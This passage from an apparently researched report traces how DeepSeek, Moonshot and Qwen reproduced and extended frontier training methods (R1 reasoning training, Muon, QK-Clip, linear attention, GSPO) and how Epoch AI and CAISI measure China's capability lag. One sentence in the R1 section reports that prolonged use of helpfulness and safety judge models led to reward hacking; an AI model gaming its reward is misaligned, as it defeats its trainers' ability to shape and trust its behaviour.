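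Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each question, the score reached 86.7%. DeepSeek had reported 71.0% instead of 77.9% in its January 2025 arXiv preprint, before publishing the higher figure in Nature that September. The difference is about two of the competition's 30 questions. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length after step 8,200 and performance jumped, so the later figure may come from a longer run. Either figure supports the main result that rewarding correct answers was enough to produce most of the ability.

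The model also began to write much longer answers and to check its work. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became common only after step 8,000. Reinforcement learning probably strengthened habits that the base model already had in a weak form, although DeepSeek presented them as behaviour that the model had developed on its own. V3-Base had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek also trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

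The quality of the base model matters a lot. DeepSeek applied the same approach to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and reported an AIME score of 47.0%, far below R1-Zero's. A lab that knew the approach but lacked a strong base model would have gained much less from it.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero solved problems well but was hard to read, and it sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one chain of thought. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to fix this:

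1. It took correct, readable solutions that R1-Zero had written to thousands of problems. Annotators and V3 rewrote them in a more natural style, and DeepSeek trained V3-Base to imitate the results. The AIME score at this point was 59.0%.
2. It applied GRPO again, with an extra reward for staying in one language. The score rose to 74.0%.
3. It had the improved model write many more solutions and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added some 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, then trained V3-Base on the combined set. The score rose to 78.1%.
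4. It ran a last stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of reasoning problems and general requests, where separate models judged helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these judges only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking. The final score was 79.8%.

All this work added only two points to R1-Zero's AIME result, and R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on a test of graduate-level science. The improvement was in general usefulness. On ArenaHard, where another model judges answers to ordinary user requests, R1-Zero scored 53.6 and R1 scored 92.3. DeepSeek got a strong problem-solver from the central insight, but needed a good deal of conventional engineering to turn it into a product.

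R1 roughly equalled the December 2024 version of o1 in mathematics, scoring 79.8% on the AIME against 79.2%. It scored lower on a test of factual recall, 30.1% against 47.0%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty accessing the model from mainland China.

DeepSeek later published the cost of the reasoning stages. R1-Zero took 101,000 H800 GPU hours, creating the training data for R1 took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. The total of 147,000 hours is about 5% of what V3 needed, and comes to $294,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. On the 512 chips DeepSeek used for the training, all of this would take about 12 days.

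Like the $5.6 million for V3, this figure excludes the cost of the experiments that led to the successful runs, such as preparatory work on a 30-billion-parameter model with A100 chips. It also excludes the cost of the base model, so a lab without one would have to pay for that too.

Some of what DeepSeek learned was detail that announcements never contain. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε, the limit in GRPO's clip function, to 10, which is very loose. A lower value discarded the training signal from many tokens and made the model worse, while a higher one could make training unstable. As with the 14-bit problem in V3, DeepSeek had to find this out by experiment, and it did so within months.

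### Moonshot's version

Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, with a different algorithm but a very similar approach. According to *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the model writes several answers to each problem, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average, as in GRPO. Unlike GRPO, it does not then divide by the group's standard deviation. Moonshot also replaced GRPO's clip with a penalty that grows with the square of the change in an answer's log-probability. It derived the penalty from mirror descent, an established optimisation method that improves a model in steps, keeping each version close to the last.

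Moonshot, too, left out PPO's second network. Its engineers suspected that the network would hurt training as well as add expense. When a model takes a wrong step halfway through a solution, a network that predicts rewards accurately would mark the step down at once. But if the model then notices the error and recovers, the whole sequence is a useful example of trial and error, and rewarding only the final answer lets the model learn from it. Moonshot also avoided tree search and step-by-step grading. DeepSeek had tried both and reported in the first version of its paper that neither had worked well.

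The two labs started training differently and chose their questions differently. Moonshot first trained its model on a small set of long, verified solutions that showed planning, checking and backtracking, so Moonshot has no equivalent of R1-Zero. To estimate how hard each question was, Moonshot had an earlier version of the model attempt it ten times and measured the success rate. It removed questions that a model could guess within eight tries without reasoning. It also removed all multiple-choice questions, whereas DeepSeek kept 22,000 in its training set for R1.

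Long answers were a particular concern for Moonshot, which let the model write up to 128,000 tokens during training. Generating such answers takes a lot of computation. Moonshot's system could stop a long answer partway, save it and continue it in a later round instead of starting again. Because the answers kept growing, Moonshot also added a reward for brevity:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest length) ÷ (longest length − shortest length)

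The lengths are those of the answers to the same question. A correct answer receives λ, so the shortest gets +0.5 if it is correct and the longest gets −0.5. A wrong answer can lose points for being long but gains nothing for being short. Moonshot adds this brevity reward to the main reward with an adjustable weight. It found that the brevity reward could slow learning early on, so it left it out at first.

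Moonshot reported that k1.5 scored 77.5% on the AIME, compared with the September figure of 74.4% for o1. The December version of o1, which DeepSeek used for comparison, scored 79.2%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, k1.5 scored 62.5%, below o1's 67.2%. Unlike R1, k1.5 could also reason about images.

Two labs succeeded with different algorithms and different starting data, which suggests that those choices were not decisive. Both labs started with a capable base model, gave it problems with checkable answers and room to reason at length, and trained it enough for long reasoning to develop. OpenAI's announcement had pointed to long reasoning and large-scale reinforcement learning, and both labs already knew how to build the rest.

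### The value of knowing that something works

In May 1954 Roger Bannister ran a mile in under four minutes, which many people had long thought impossible, and John Landy ran one faster 46 days later. People now use "four-minute mile" for the effect of learning that something is possible. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes a similar effect in which labs put effort into copying a breakthrough once a rival has shown that it can be done.

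Knowing that a rival has made an idea work helps a lab with few chips decide whether to try it. Suppose, for illustration, that managers think an idea has a 10% chance of working. Trying it makes financial sense only if the payoff from success is more than ten times the cost. If a rival's success raises the chance to 80%, the payoff need only exceed 1.25 times the cost. The same reasoning applies to continuing a project. R1-Zero's training ran for thousands of steps before the word "wait" became common in its reasoning, and a team that doubted the approach might have stopped earlier or moved its chips to another project.

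Epoch AI gives AlphaFold 2 as an earlier example. Google DeepMind's system, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, won an international contest in late 2020. At that point, outsiders knew only the outline of its design: a single network turned groups of related protein sequences into a finished structure, it used attention, and part of it accounted for rotations in space. They did not have the detailed architecture or the training method. About seven months after the contest, academics led by a group at the University of Washington published their own system, RoseTTAFold, on the same day that DeepMind published its full paper.

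RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but did not match it, scoring about 80 against about 90 on a measure of structural similarity for the contest's proteins, by Epoch AI's reading of a published graph. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, about half of AlphaFold 2's 3 × 10²¹. But Epoch AI seems to have assumed that the chips ran in their slower 16-bit mode. In the faster mode designed for neural networks, they would have done roughly four times as many operations in the same hours, so it is unclear which system took less computation to train.

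The comparison suggests that an outline helps specialists a lot, but that their reproduction can still be worse than the original. R1 came closer to matching o1 than RoseTTAFold did to matching AlphaFold 2, and it took less time. DeepSeek had an advantage because it could check mathematical answers automatically and already had a base model to build on, while the protein researchers had to train a new network.

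### Why o1 was a favourable case

DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, but the gap could be considerably longer if measured from when each lab first had a working model. OpenAI had o1 internally before September, and Epoch AI thinks it had probably finished developing the model some time before the announcement. The public dates are still the right ones for measuring technique lag, because other labs could not respond to a model they had not heard of. However, some of DeepSeek's work may have begun before o1 appeared. If so, part of R1 was independent invention, which would show research ability but be weaker evidence of absorption.

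American labs also followed quickly. Google released an experimental reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on 19 December 2024, 98 days after o1-preview. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with an extended reasoning mode, on 24 February 2025, 165 days after o1-preview. Both came out later than DeepSeek's and Qwen's previews, but labs differ in how soon they release a working model. Epoch AI repeats hearsay that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning within about two weeks of o1's announcement. This is weak evidence, but R1 took only 12 days of computing on 512 chips, so two weeks is plausible for a lab that had its tools ready.

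So the episode shows that several Chinese labs were good enough to turn a short public description into a competitive model, and that ability is what matters for the value of a stolen secret. It does not show that Chinese labs are better than American ones at absorbing frontier techniques.

The low cost of copying o1 limits how far this result applies to other techniques. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that understood a rival's method immediately would still need a new training run, which might take three months. That delay applies to new pre-training methods, but DeepSeek could add reasoning to an existing model in days once it knew what to do. After DeepSeek published its method, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a simple number game for about $30. Most advances in pre-training would cost far more even to test properly.

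Estimates of total training compute can mislead about how efficiently DeepSeek reproduced o1's reasoning method. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, ten times as many. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training, and OpenAI has confirmed neither. If both assumptions hold, the difference comes almost entirely from the base models. It then reflects DeepSeek's efficiency in pre-training V3 and is almost no evidence of whether DeepSeek used less compute to reproduce the reasoning method than OpenAI used to develop it.

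To sell o1, OpenAI also had to reveal the most useful part of the secret, which was that having a model think before answering works. Its graphs also showed rivals that more training would bring further gains. A technique that only makes pre-training cheaper may leave no public trace, so rivals might not know there is anything to reproduce.

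## How Moonshot and Qwen scaled and extended others' methods

Outsiders usually learn of a more efficient way to train or run a model only when someone publishes it. Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team built large models using two such published methods, the Muon optimiser and a form of linear attention.

### What Muon does to an update

For years most labs adjusted their models' weights with AdamW, an optimiser that works out the change to each weight separately. Most of a model's weights are held in rectangular tables called matrices, and Muon instead treats each matrix as a unit. Keller Jordan and six co-authors described Muon in December 2024, when the evidence for it came from small models. According to PyPI, the main public index of Python software, Muon brought a 1.35-fold improvement in the speed record for training a model as good as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released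 in 2019.

Muon changes a matrix like this:

1. It keeps a running total of gradients, which are tables showing how the loss would respond to a change in each weight. At every step the old total shrinks by 5% and Muon adds the newest gradient.
2. It treats the total as a sum of separate directions of change, each with its own strength. A few directions are usually far stronger than the rest, and Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal.
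3. It multiplies the result by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts it from the weights.

Calculating the strengths exactly would be slow. Muon scales the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1 and then runs a short series of matrix multiplications five times. Each run replaces every strength x with

3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

After five runs, two directions that started with strengths of 1 and 0.01 both have a strength of about 0.7. This keeps the stronger direction from dominating the update, so the model learns from both at about the same speed.

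### Making Muon work in larger models

Moonshot published its own version about eleven weeks after Jordan's post, in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025). Jianlin Su, one of the paper's authors, had written a mathematical analysis of Muon in the same month as the post. Su was already well known for inventing the rotation that most language models use to mark a token's position. Cohen and Levinthal think this kind of prior knowledge helps an organisation spot a useful finding.

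Moonshot found that Muon's advantage shrank as models grew and trained on more text, partly because the weights kept growing until they left the range in which 16-bit numbers are precise. Moonshot added weight decay, a standard part of AdamW that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In a test on an 800-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, plain Muon reduced the loss faster at first, but Muon with weight decay finished with a lower loss than plain Muon or AdamW.

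The size of the updates also depended on the shape of the matrix. The typical change to a weight is 1 ÷ √(longer side), so a matrix with a side of 8,192 gets changes only a quarter as large as one whose longer side is 512. Moonshot cancelled this out with an extra factor:

new weights = old weights − η × (0.2 × √(longer side) × O + λ × old weights)

where O is the equalised matrix from step 2, η is the learning rate and λ sets the amount of weight decay. The 0.2 brings the changes to about the size AdamW would make, so a lab can keep the settings it has already tuned for AdamW. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers had made similar changes at about the same time, so these fixes were within reach of anyone who tried Muon at this scale.

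Splitting the work among chips took more engineering. With AdamW, each chip can update its own share of the weights independently, but Muon needs the whole matrix. On each chip, Moonshot's software gathers the full matrix, runs the calculation and keeps only that chip's share of the result. *Dion* (2025), a paper proposing an alternative to Muon, estimated that this repeated work would become a serious burden in a model like the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The burden is probably smaller in Moonshot's later models, because they use a mixture of experts, which has many small matrices instead of Llama 3's few enormous ones.

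Moonshot estimated that Muon reaches the same loss as AdamW with about 52% of the training compute. *Muon* (2025), an outside test on small models, got 48% to 52%. But Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford, who tuned AdamW very carefully, found a much smaller advantage in 2025. The speed-up from optimisers of Muon's type fell from 1.4 times in models with 100 million parameters to 1.1 times in models with 1.2 billion. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested two mixture-of-experts designs, one of them Nvidia's, using up to about 5 × 10²² operations. Muon matched or beat AdamW in these tests. Unlike AdamW, it also kept improving with larger batches, which let a lab use more chips at once.

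Muon seems to be better than AdamW, but the saving may well be less than twofold for a very large model. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train by the usual rule of thumb, some 60 times the largest of these tests. Measuring the saving at that size would require repeating the whole run with AdamW.

### Exploding attention scores in Kimi K2

Moonshot released K2, a model with just over a trillion parameters, in July 2025. While preparing for it, Moonshot had trained a 53-billion-parameter model with plain Muon, and the largest attention scores soon passed 1,000. Scores that large can concentrate nearly all of a head's attention on a single token, and training may then become unstable or fail.

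Moonshot saw this more often with Muon than with AdamW. *Kimi K2* (2025) attributes the difference to Muon strengthening many directions in a matrix at once, while AdamW mostly strengthens a few. An attention score depends on the product of two matrices, one that produces the query and one that produces the key, so growth in one multiplies growth in the other.

Neither of the usual remedies for large scores suited K2. One caps the score after the multiplication, but the queries and keys can still keep growing. The other rescales every key to a standard size. K2 uses DeepSeek's latent attention, which never fully expands the keys when the model is running, so there is no complete key to rescale. Moonshot's use of DeepSeek's attention therefore ruled out a standard fix for a problem that came with the method it borrowed from Jordan.

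Moonshot addressed this with QK-Clip, which rescales attention weights after an update if scores grow too large. It checks the largest score S that each attention head produced in the latest batch. If S is above 100, it calculates γ = 100 ÷ S and multiplies the head's query and key matrices by √γ each. For example, if S is 400, γ is 0.25, so each matrix is halved and their product falls to a quarter, which brings the score back to 100. In latent attention, the heads share a positional key, so shrinking it for one head would affect all the others. QK-Clip therefore leaves that key unchanged and multiplies the positional part of the head's query matrix by the full γ.

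Moonshot calls the combination of Muon and QK-Clip MuonClip. K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with no spikes in its loss. The published loss curve is good evidence that the fix works, because it is unsmoothed and shows every step after the very beginning. The largest attention scores sat at the limit of 100 early on, then fell on their own after about 30% of the training steps. According to *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), Chinese notes on the K2 report, 12.7% of the attention heads triggered the clip at least once in the first 70,000 steps, and none did after that.

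Moonshot also took most of K2's architecture from DeepSeek-V3, including the 61 layers and the eight experts per token, and changed parts of it based on its own tests. It raised the number of experts from 256 to 384 because small-scale tests showed that a model with more experts to choose from learns more from the same compute. In those tests, V3's ratio of 32 experts for every active one needed 1.15 times as much compute as K2's ratio of 48 to reach the same loss. Moonshot also halved the number of attention heads to 64. Keeping 128 would have cut the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2% but added 83% to the computation needed to run the model on a text of 128,000 tokens.

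Moonshot trained K2 partly on text that a language model had reworded, an idea it credits to an earlier method called WRAP. Training on ten rewordings of a text gave a score of 28.9% on a test of factual recall, compared with 23.8% for training ten times on the original. Rewording aims to get more learning from each token, which matters more to a lab running out of good text than to one short of chips.

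### Linear attention in Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear

Linear attention replaces the growing cache of ordinary attention with a table of fixed size. The simplest version adds each new key and value to the table, and the entries increasingly interfere with one another as the text gets longer.

Gated DeltaNet, which Songlin Yang, Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh published in December 2024, deals with the blurring in two ways. It lets old entries fade, and it writes only corrections. For each token, the table S changes as follows:

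faded table: S′ = α × S

new table: S′ + β × (v − S′k) × kᵀ

k and v are the token's key and value, and the model computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, for each token. S′k is the value that the faded table already gives for this key. The update moves that value towards v, unless the two are already equal, in which case the bracket is zero and nothing changes.

A fixed-size table cannot store everything in a long text exactly, so labs keep some layers of full attention. The Qwen team's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, has three layers of Gated DeltaNet for every layer of full attention and uses 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token. Qwen reported that training it took 9.3% of the compute spent on Qwen3-32B, and that it ran over ten times as fast on texts of more than 32,000 tokens. Much of the saving in training compute came from using fewer parameters per token and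 training on less text, rather than from linear attention. Qwen3-32B uses all 32 billion parameters for every token and trained on 36 trillion tokens, while Qwen3-Next trained on 15 trillion.

Moonshot made a cleaner comparison in October 2025, when *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) described a model that changed how the table fades. Gated DeltaNet fades the whole table at one rate, α, per token and head. Kimi Delta Attention uses 128 rates, so one part of the table can keep a fact for the whole document while another loses its contents within a few tokens (*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*). If all 128 rates are equal, the method reduces to Gated DeltaNet.

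Kimi Linear has 48 billion parameters and again about three linear layers for each full one. Moonshot compared it with a model that used full latent attention throughout but had the same training recipe, and reported better results for Kimi Linear across its tests. It also claims up to 75% less cache, which follows from the layer ratio because only about a quarter of the layers keep a growing cache. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* page reports measured speeds about the same as full attention on texts of 4,000 tokens, 3.98 times as fast at 128,000 and 6.3 times as fast at a million when writing output. The gains are therefore large only for very long texts.

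MiniMax had less success with a mixed design. In early 2025 it used a different kind of linear attention in seven of every eight layers, but it returned to full attention for its M2 model that October because the mixed design had been weaker at complex multi-step reasoning. Neither Qwen nor Moonshot could assume that one would work well in a large model.

Kimi Linear is also weaker evidence about what a lab can learn from documents alone, because its authors include Songlin Yang and Yu Zhang, who had built the main open-source software library for linear attention together. Moonshot had help from people who had developed the method, which a thief with only a copy of a rival's notes would lack.

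### Qwen's gated attention and GSPO

The Qwen team's best-known basic research is a small change to attention. A head's attention shares must add up to one, so even when no token is relevant, the attention has to go somewhere. It usually goes to the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. Zihan Qiu and colleagues at Qwen added a gate after the attention step. The gate multiplies each number that a head produces by a value between 0 and 1, computed from the current token, so it can reduce the head's output when that output isn't useful. One of the two techniques that DeepSeek credited to OpenAI in V4 addresses the same problem.

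Neural networks have used gates for decades. Qwen worked out where to put one in the attention layer and why it helps by comparing about 30 variants in models of up to 15 billion parameters, trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. With the gate, the share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, training became more stable, and the model handled long texts better. The paper won a best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's main conferences. Qwen3-Next uses the gate in its full-attention layers.

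Qwen's other contribution, group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), is a revision of DeepSeek's GRPO. The change is in the probability ratio that limits how far an update can move the model. DeepSeek's R1 paper writes this ratio for a whole answer, but the original version of GRPO and most software calculate it separately for each token. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer:

s = (probability of the answer now ÷ probability when the model wrote it)^(1 ÷ number of tokens)

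If an update doubles the probability of the first token in a four-token answer, halves that of the second and leaves the other two unchanged, the answer as a whole is exactly as likely as before. Token-level weighting still treats the first two tokens very differently, while GSPO gives all four the same weight, (2 × 0.5 × 1 × 1)^(1/4) = 1. Qwen argues that the correction should apply to the whole answer because the reward does. The ratio for one token is based on a single sample, and the noise adds up over thousands of tokens.

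The noise is worse in a mixture-of-experts model, because the router may send the same token to different experts after an update. In one of its models, Qwen found that a single update changed about 10% of the experts activated for the same answer. Qwen had previously stabilised training by recording the router's choices and forcing the model to repeat them, and GSPO made that unnecessary. DeepSeek had the same problem but kept GRPO and held the router's choices fixed, so GSPO is evidently a good solution but not the only one that works in a large model.

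### Kimi K3 and Qwen's 2026 models

After two updates to K2, in January and April 2026, Moonshot introduced K3 on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, called it essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear. The basic dimensions are easy to compare with its predecessors':

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
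| Active parameters per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion | 104 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 93 |
| Layers with full attention | 61 | 61 | 24 |
| Experts to choose from | 256 | 384 | 896 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Anyone who downloads K3 can check its architecture. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) examined it and found 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of gated latent attention, arranged in the same pattern as in Kimi Linear. Qwen had studied this kind of gate. Every fourth layer, plus the last one, uses full attention. Among the other mixed designs of 2026 that the paper counted, the most common share of full-attention layers is also about one in four.

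Moonshot used a design called LatentMoE to reach 896 experts in K3. The model compresses each token before sending it to the specialised experts, which reduces traffic between chips. Only the shared experts receive full-size tokens. Raschka considers this essentially the same as the design in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Spreading work evenly across so many experts is hard, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* presents K3's method, quantile balancing, as an improvement on DeepSeek-V3's.

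K3 also changes how layers pass results upwards, as DeepSeek's V4 did with hyper-connections, but it uses Moonshot's "attention residuals". These let a layer give different weights to the results of earlier layers, using a form of attention across the model's depth. Keeping every layer's result would take too much memory, so K3 adds them up within blocks of about 12 layers, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, and applies this attention between the blocks. Raschka, citing Moonshot's report, puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in use, for a small but consistent improvement.

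The claim that K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2 is harder to assess. Moonshot's release statement, 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day"), defines this as about 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of compute when a lab splits its compute optimally between model size and data. The figure combines the effects of the new architecture with those of better data and training recipes, so it reveals little about any one technique. Testing it would require a series of training runs with both recipes, and Moonshot has not released its training data. Critics have also suggested that some of K3's ability comes from distillation, which would inflate the apparent gain from architecture.

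According to the same statement, Moonshot built K3 without ample computing power. Some of the software it released fits that account. FlashKDA, its code for Kimi Delta Attention, processes input 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as the standard open-source version on Nvidia's H20, a measurement anyone with that chip can repeat.

Qwen has kept its mixture of linear and full attention. Qwen3.5, from February 2026, uses it in a model with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) describes the more recent Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, and keeps an attention cache in every fourth layer. The model also looks up short sequences of tokens in a separate table of 51 billion parameters. This is another way to enlarge a model with little extra computation, though the table takes up memory. DeepSeek had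 published a similar design, Engram, in January 2026.

### Adoption outside the two labs

PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's rule for the size of updates and Moonshot's. DeepSeek used a slightly altered form of Moonshot's version for V4. By October 2026, *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) had described Muon with weight decay as "standard practice". Part of how a field adopts a method is by finding its flaws, and *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026), which also starts from Moonshot's rule, reports the side effect named in its title.

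Arcee, an American start-up, trained its Trinity Large model with Muon and gave it gated attention. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites Kimi K2 and Kimi Linear. The borrowing is even plainer in A.X K2, a 688-billion-parameter model that South Korea's government sponsored as part of a programme to reduce dependence on foreign AI. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers chose 64 attention heads based on Moonshot's findings. Like DeepSeek-V3, the model has 61 layers and 256 experts, of which it uses eight per token.

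Kimi Delta Attention has spread less far, but European academics analysed and extended it in *Complex KDA* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash appears to combine Kimi Delta Attention with DeepSeek's sparse attention, judging by the technical details in *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories*. Hugging Face, the American company that hosts most open models, added GSPO to its training library.

Moonshot and Qwen publish their methods, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose very little about how they train their leading models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those three companies learned anything from Moonshot or Qwen, or had already found equivalent methods and kept them secret.

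### Absorption and original research

Moonshot's work on Muon seems to have started as absorption and become research. Jordan supplied the idea, and Moonshot found and fixed the problems that appeared in larger models. Moonshot also invented QK-Clip, but needed it only because it had adopted Muon and latent attention together. Kimi Delta Attention and GSPO are modest extensions of Gated DeltaNet and GRPO, respectively. Of these methods, gated attention is the least based on any single predecessor. Cohen and Levinthal would expect this mixture of borrowing and research.

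Public dates give a rough idea of the pace. Moonshot had Muon working in a 16-billion-parameter model eleven weeks after Jordan's post, and in a trillion-parameter model after seven months. Gated DeltaNet took nine months to reach Qwen3-Next. Nvidia announced LatentMoE in December 2025, and Moonshot released a model using it seven months later. These lags are longer than the one for o1's reasoning method, as one would expect of changes that require a new pre-training run.

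If Moonshot and Qwen now supply useful methods as well as adopt them, they do not fit the friction argument, in which the recipient struggles to use what it obtains. But this exchange also makes it harder to say what they would gain from theft. A lab that can repair Muon could probably repair a stolen optimiser too, but it might equally have found a similar one in the open literature. Nearly all the outside ideas in this record came with a paper, working code or, in Yang's case, the inventor, while a stolen method might come with none of these.

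## How far behind the resulting models are

Chinese labs quickly learned to build reasoning models, but took much longer to match the best one OpenAI had built. DeepSeek and Qwen had working reasoning models within eleven weeks of OpenAI's o1-preview announcement. OpenAI released a stronger model, o3, in April 2025, and by the end of that year no Chinese model had matched it on one of the broadest measures of capability.

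Capability lag, the time from a leading model's release to another lab's release of a model that scores as well, can be long even when technique lag is short. Once a method works in a smaller model, as Muon did for Moonshot, the lab still has to find out which settings work in a large one, collect enough chips and data, and finish a training run. Having few chips slows this work. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Meanwhile the leader releases a better model, so a lab could copy every technique within two months and still stay seven months behind.

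### How Epoch AI calculates the gap

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even when they have taken different tests. As the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, it assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C and on two properties of the benchmark, its difficulty D and its slope s. One can write this as

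expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how sharply scores rise with capability, so a benchmark with a steep slope separates similar models well. The index uses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together. On the resulting scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

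Epoch AI then works out the gap between the countries like this:

1. It lists the models that had the highest ECI in their country when they came out, leaving out the first on each side because the data only begin in January 2023.
2. For each day, it takes the score of the best Chinese model so far.
3. It finds the last day on which the leading American model scored the same or worse, treating scores within one point as equal.
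4. The time between those two days is the gap.

On 1 December 2025, the best Chinese score was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. An American model first beat that score on 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, which scores 146.8. The gap on 1 December was therefore seven and a half months, and it would grow by a day each day until a Chinese lab released a better model.

From 2023 to late 2025, Chinese models lagged the frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The 14-month lag came at the start of the period, when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024.

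The gap on any single day is much less certain than the average gap. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Qwen3-Max, for example, runs from 139.8 to 153.2, or from roughly the level of DeepSeek-R1 to above that of GPT-5. The one-point tolerance also matters, because one point represents about five weeks of progress at the American frontier, which rose by about 28 points in the 32 months between GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

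In a newer comparison, Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points since January 2026. This is a fair stand-in for the gap between Chinese and American models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones do not.

The eight-point gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released some eight months apart, so it suggests less improvement than the four-month lag does. The two figures can both be right because frontier models improve in jumps. When an American lab releases a much stronger model, the gap in points widens immediately, while the gap in months grows only as time passes without a Chinese model matching it. The lag in months will therefore look short for a while after a big jump.

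### The American government's test of DeepSeek V4

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) judged it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and put it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. It used nine benchmarks in five fields. These are the results for V4-Pro and two American models:

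| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software: SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software: PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science: FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science: GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
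| Mathematics: PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Combined rating | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI's statistical model resembles Epoch AI's but works with individual tasks and has no slopes, so the chance of success depends only on the difference between the model's capability and the task's difficulty. Each 200-point increase on its capability scale triples the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro is about 200 points below Opus 4.6 and 460 below GPT-5.5, so on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

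CAISI read DeepSeek's own results as implying that V4-Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The six-month disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek comes mostly from the choice of tests. V4-Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but fell far behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose questions are not public. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly.

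Still, the eight-month estimate depends heavily on CAISI's weighting, and another equally defensible weighting would have given a shorter lag. CAISI gave each field equal weight, so the single cybersecurity test and the single abstract-reasoning test each counted as much as all three mathematics tests together. Those two tests were among V4-Pro's worst results, and CAISI estimated the cybersecurity score from only part of the test. Outsiders also cannot check PortBench, which CAISI built itself and had not yet described in detail.

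CAISI also has a political mandate. According to NIST, its parent standards agency, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and assess the state of international competition in AI. Its report was still partly favorable, finding V4-Pro cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. The news coverage was harsher. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* described Chinese models as losing ground, whereas CAISI wrote that the American lead tends to be roughly eight months, which implies a steady gap.

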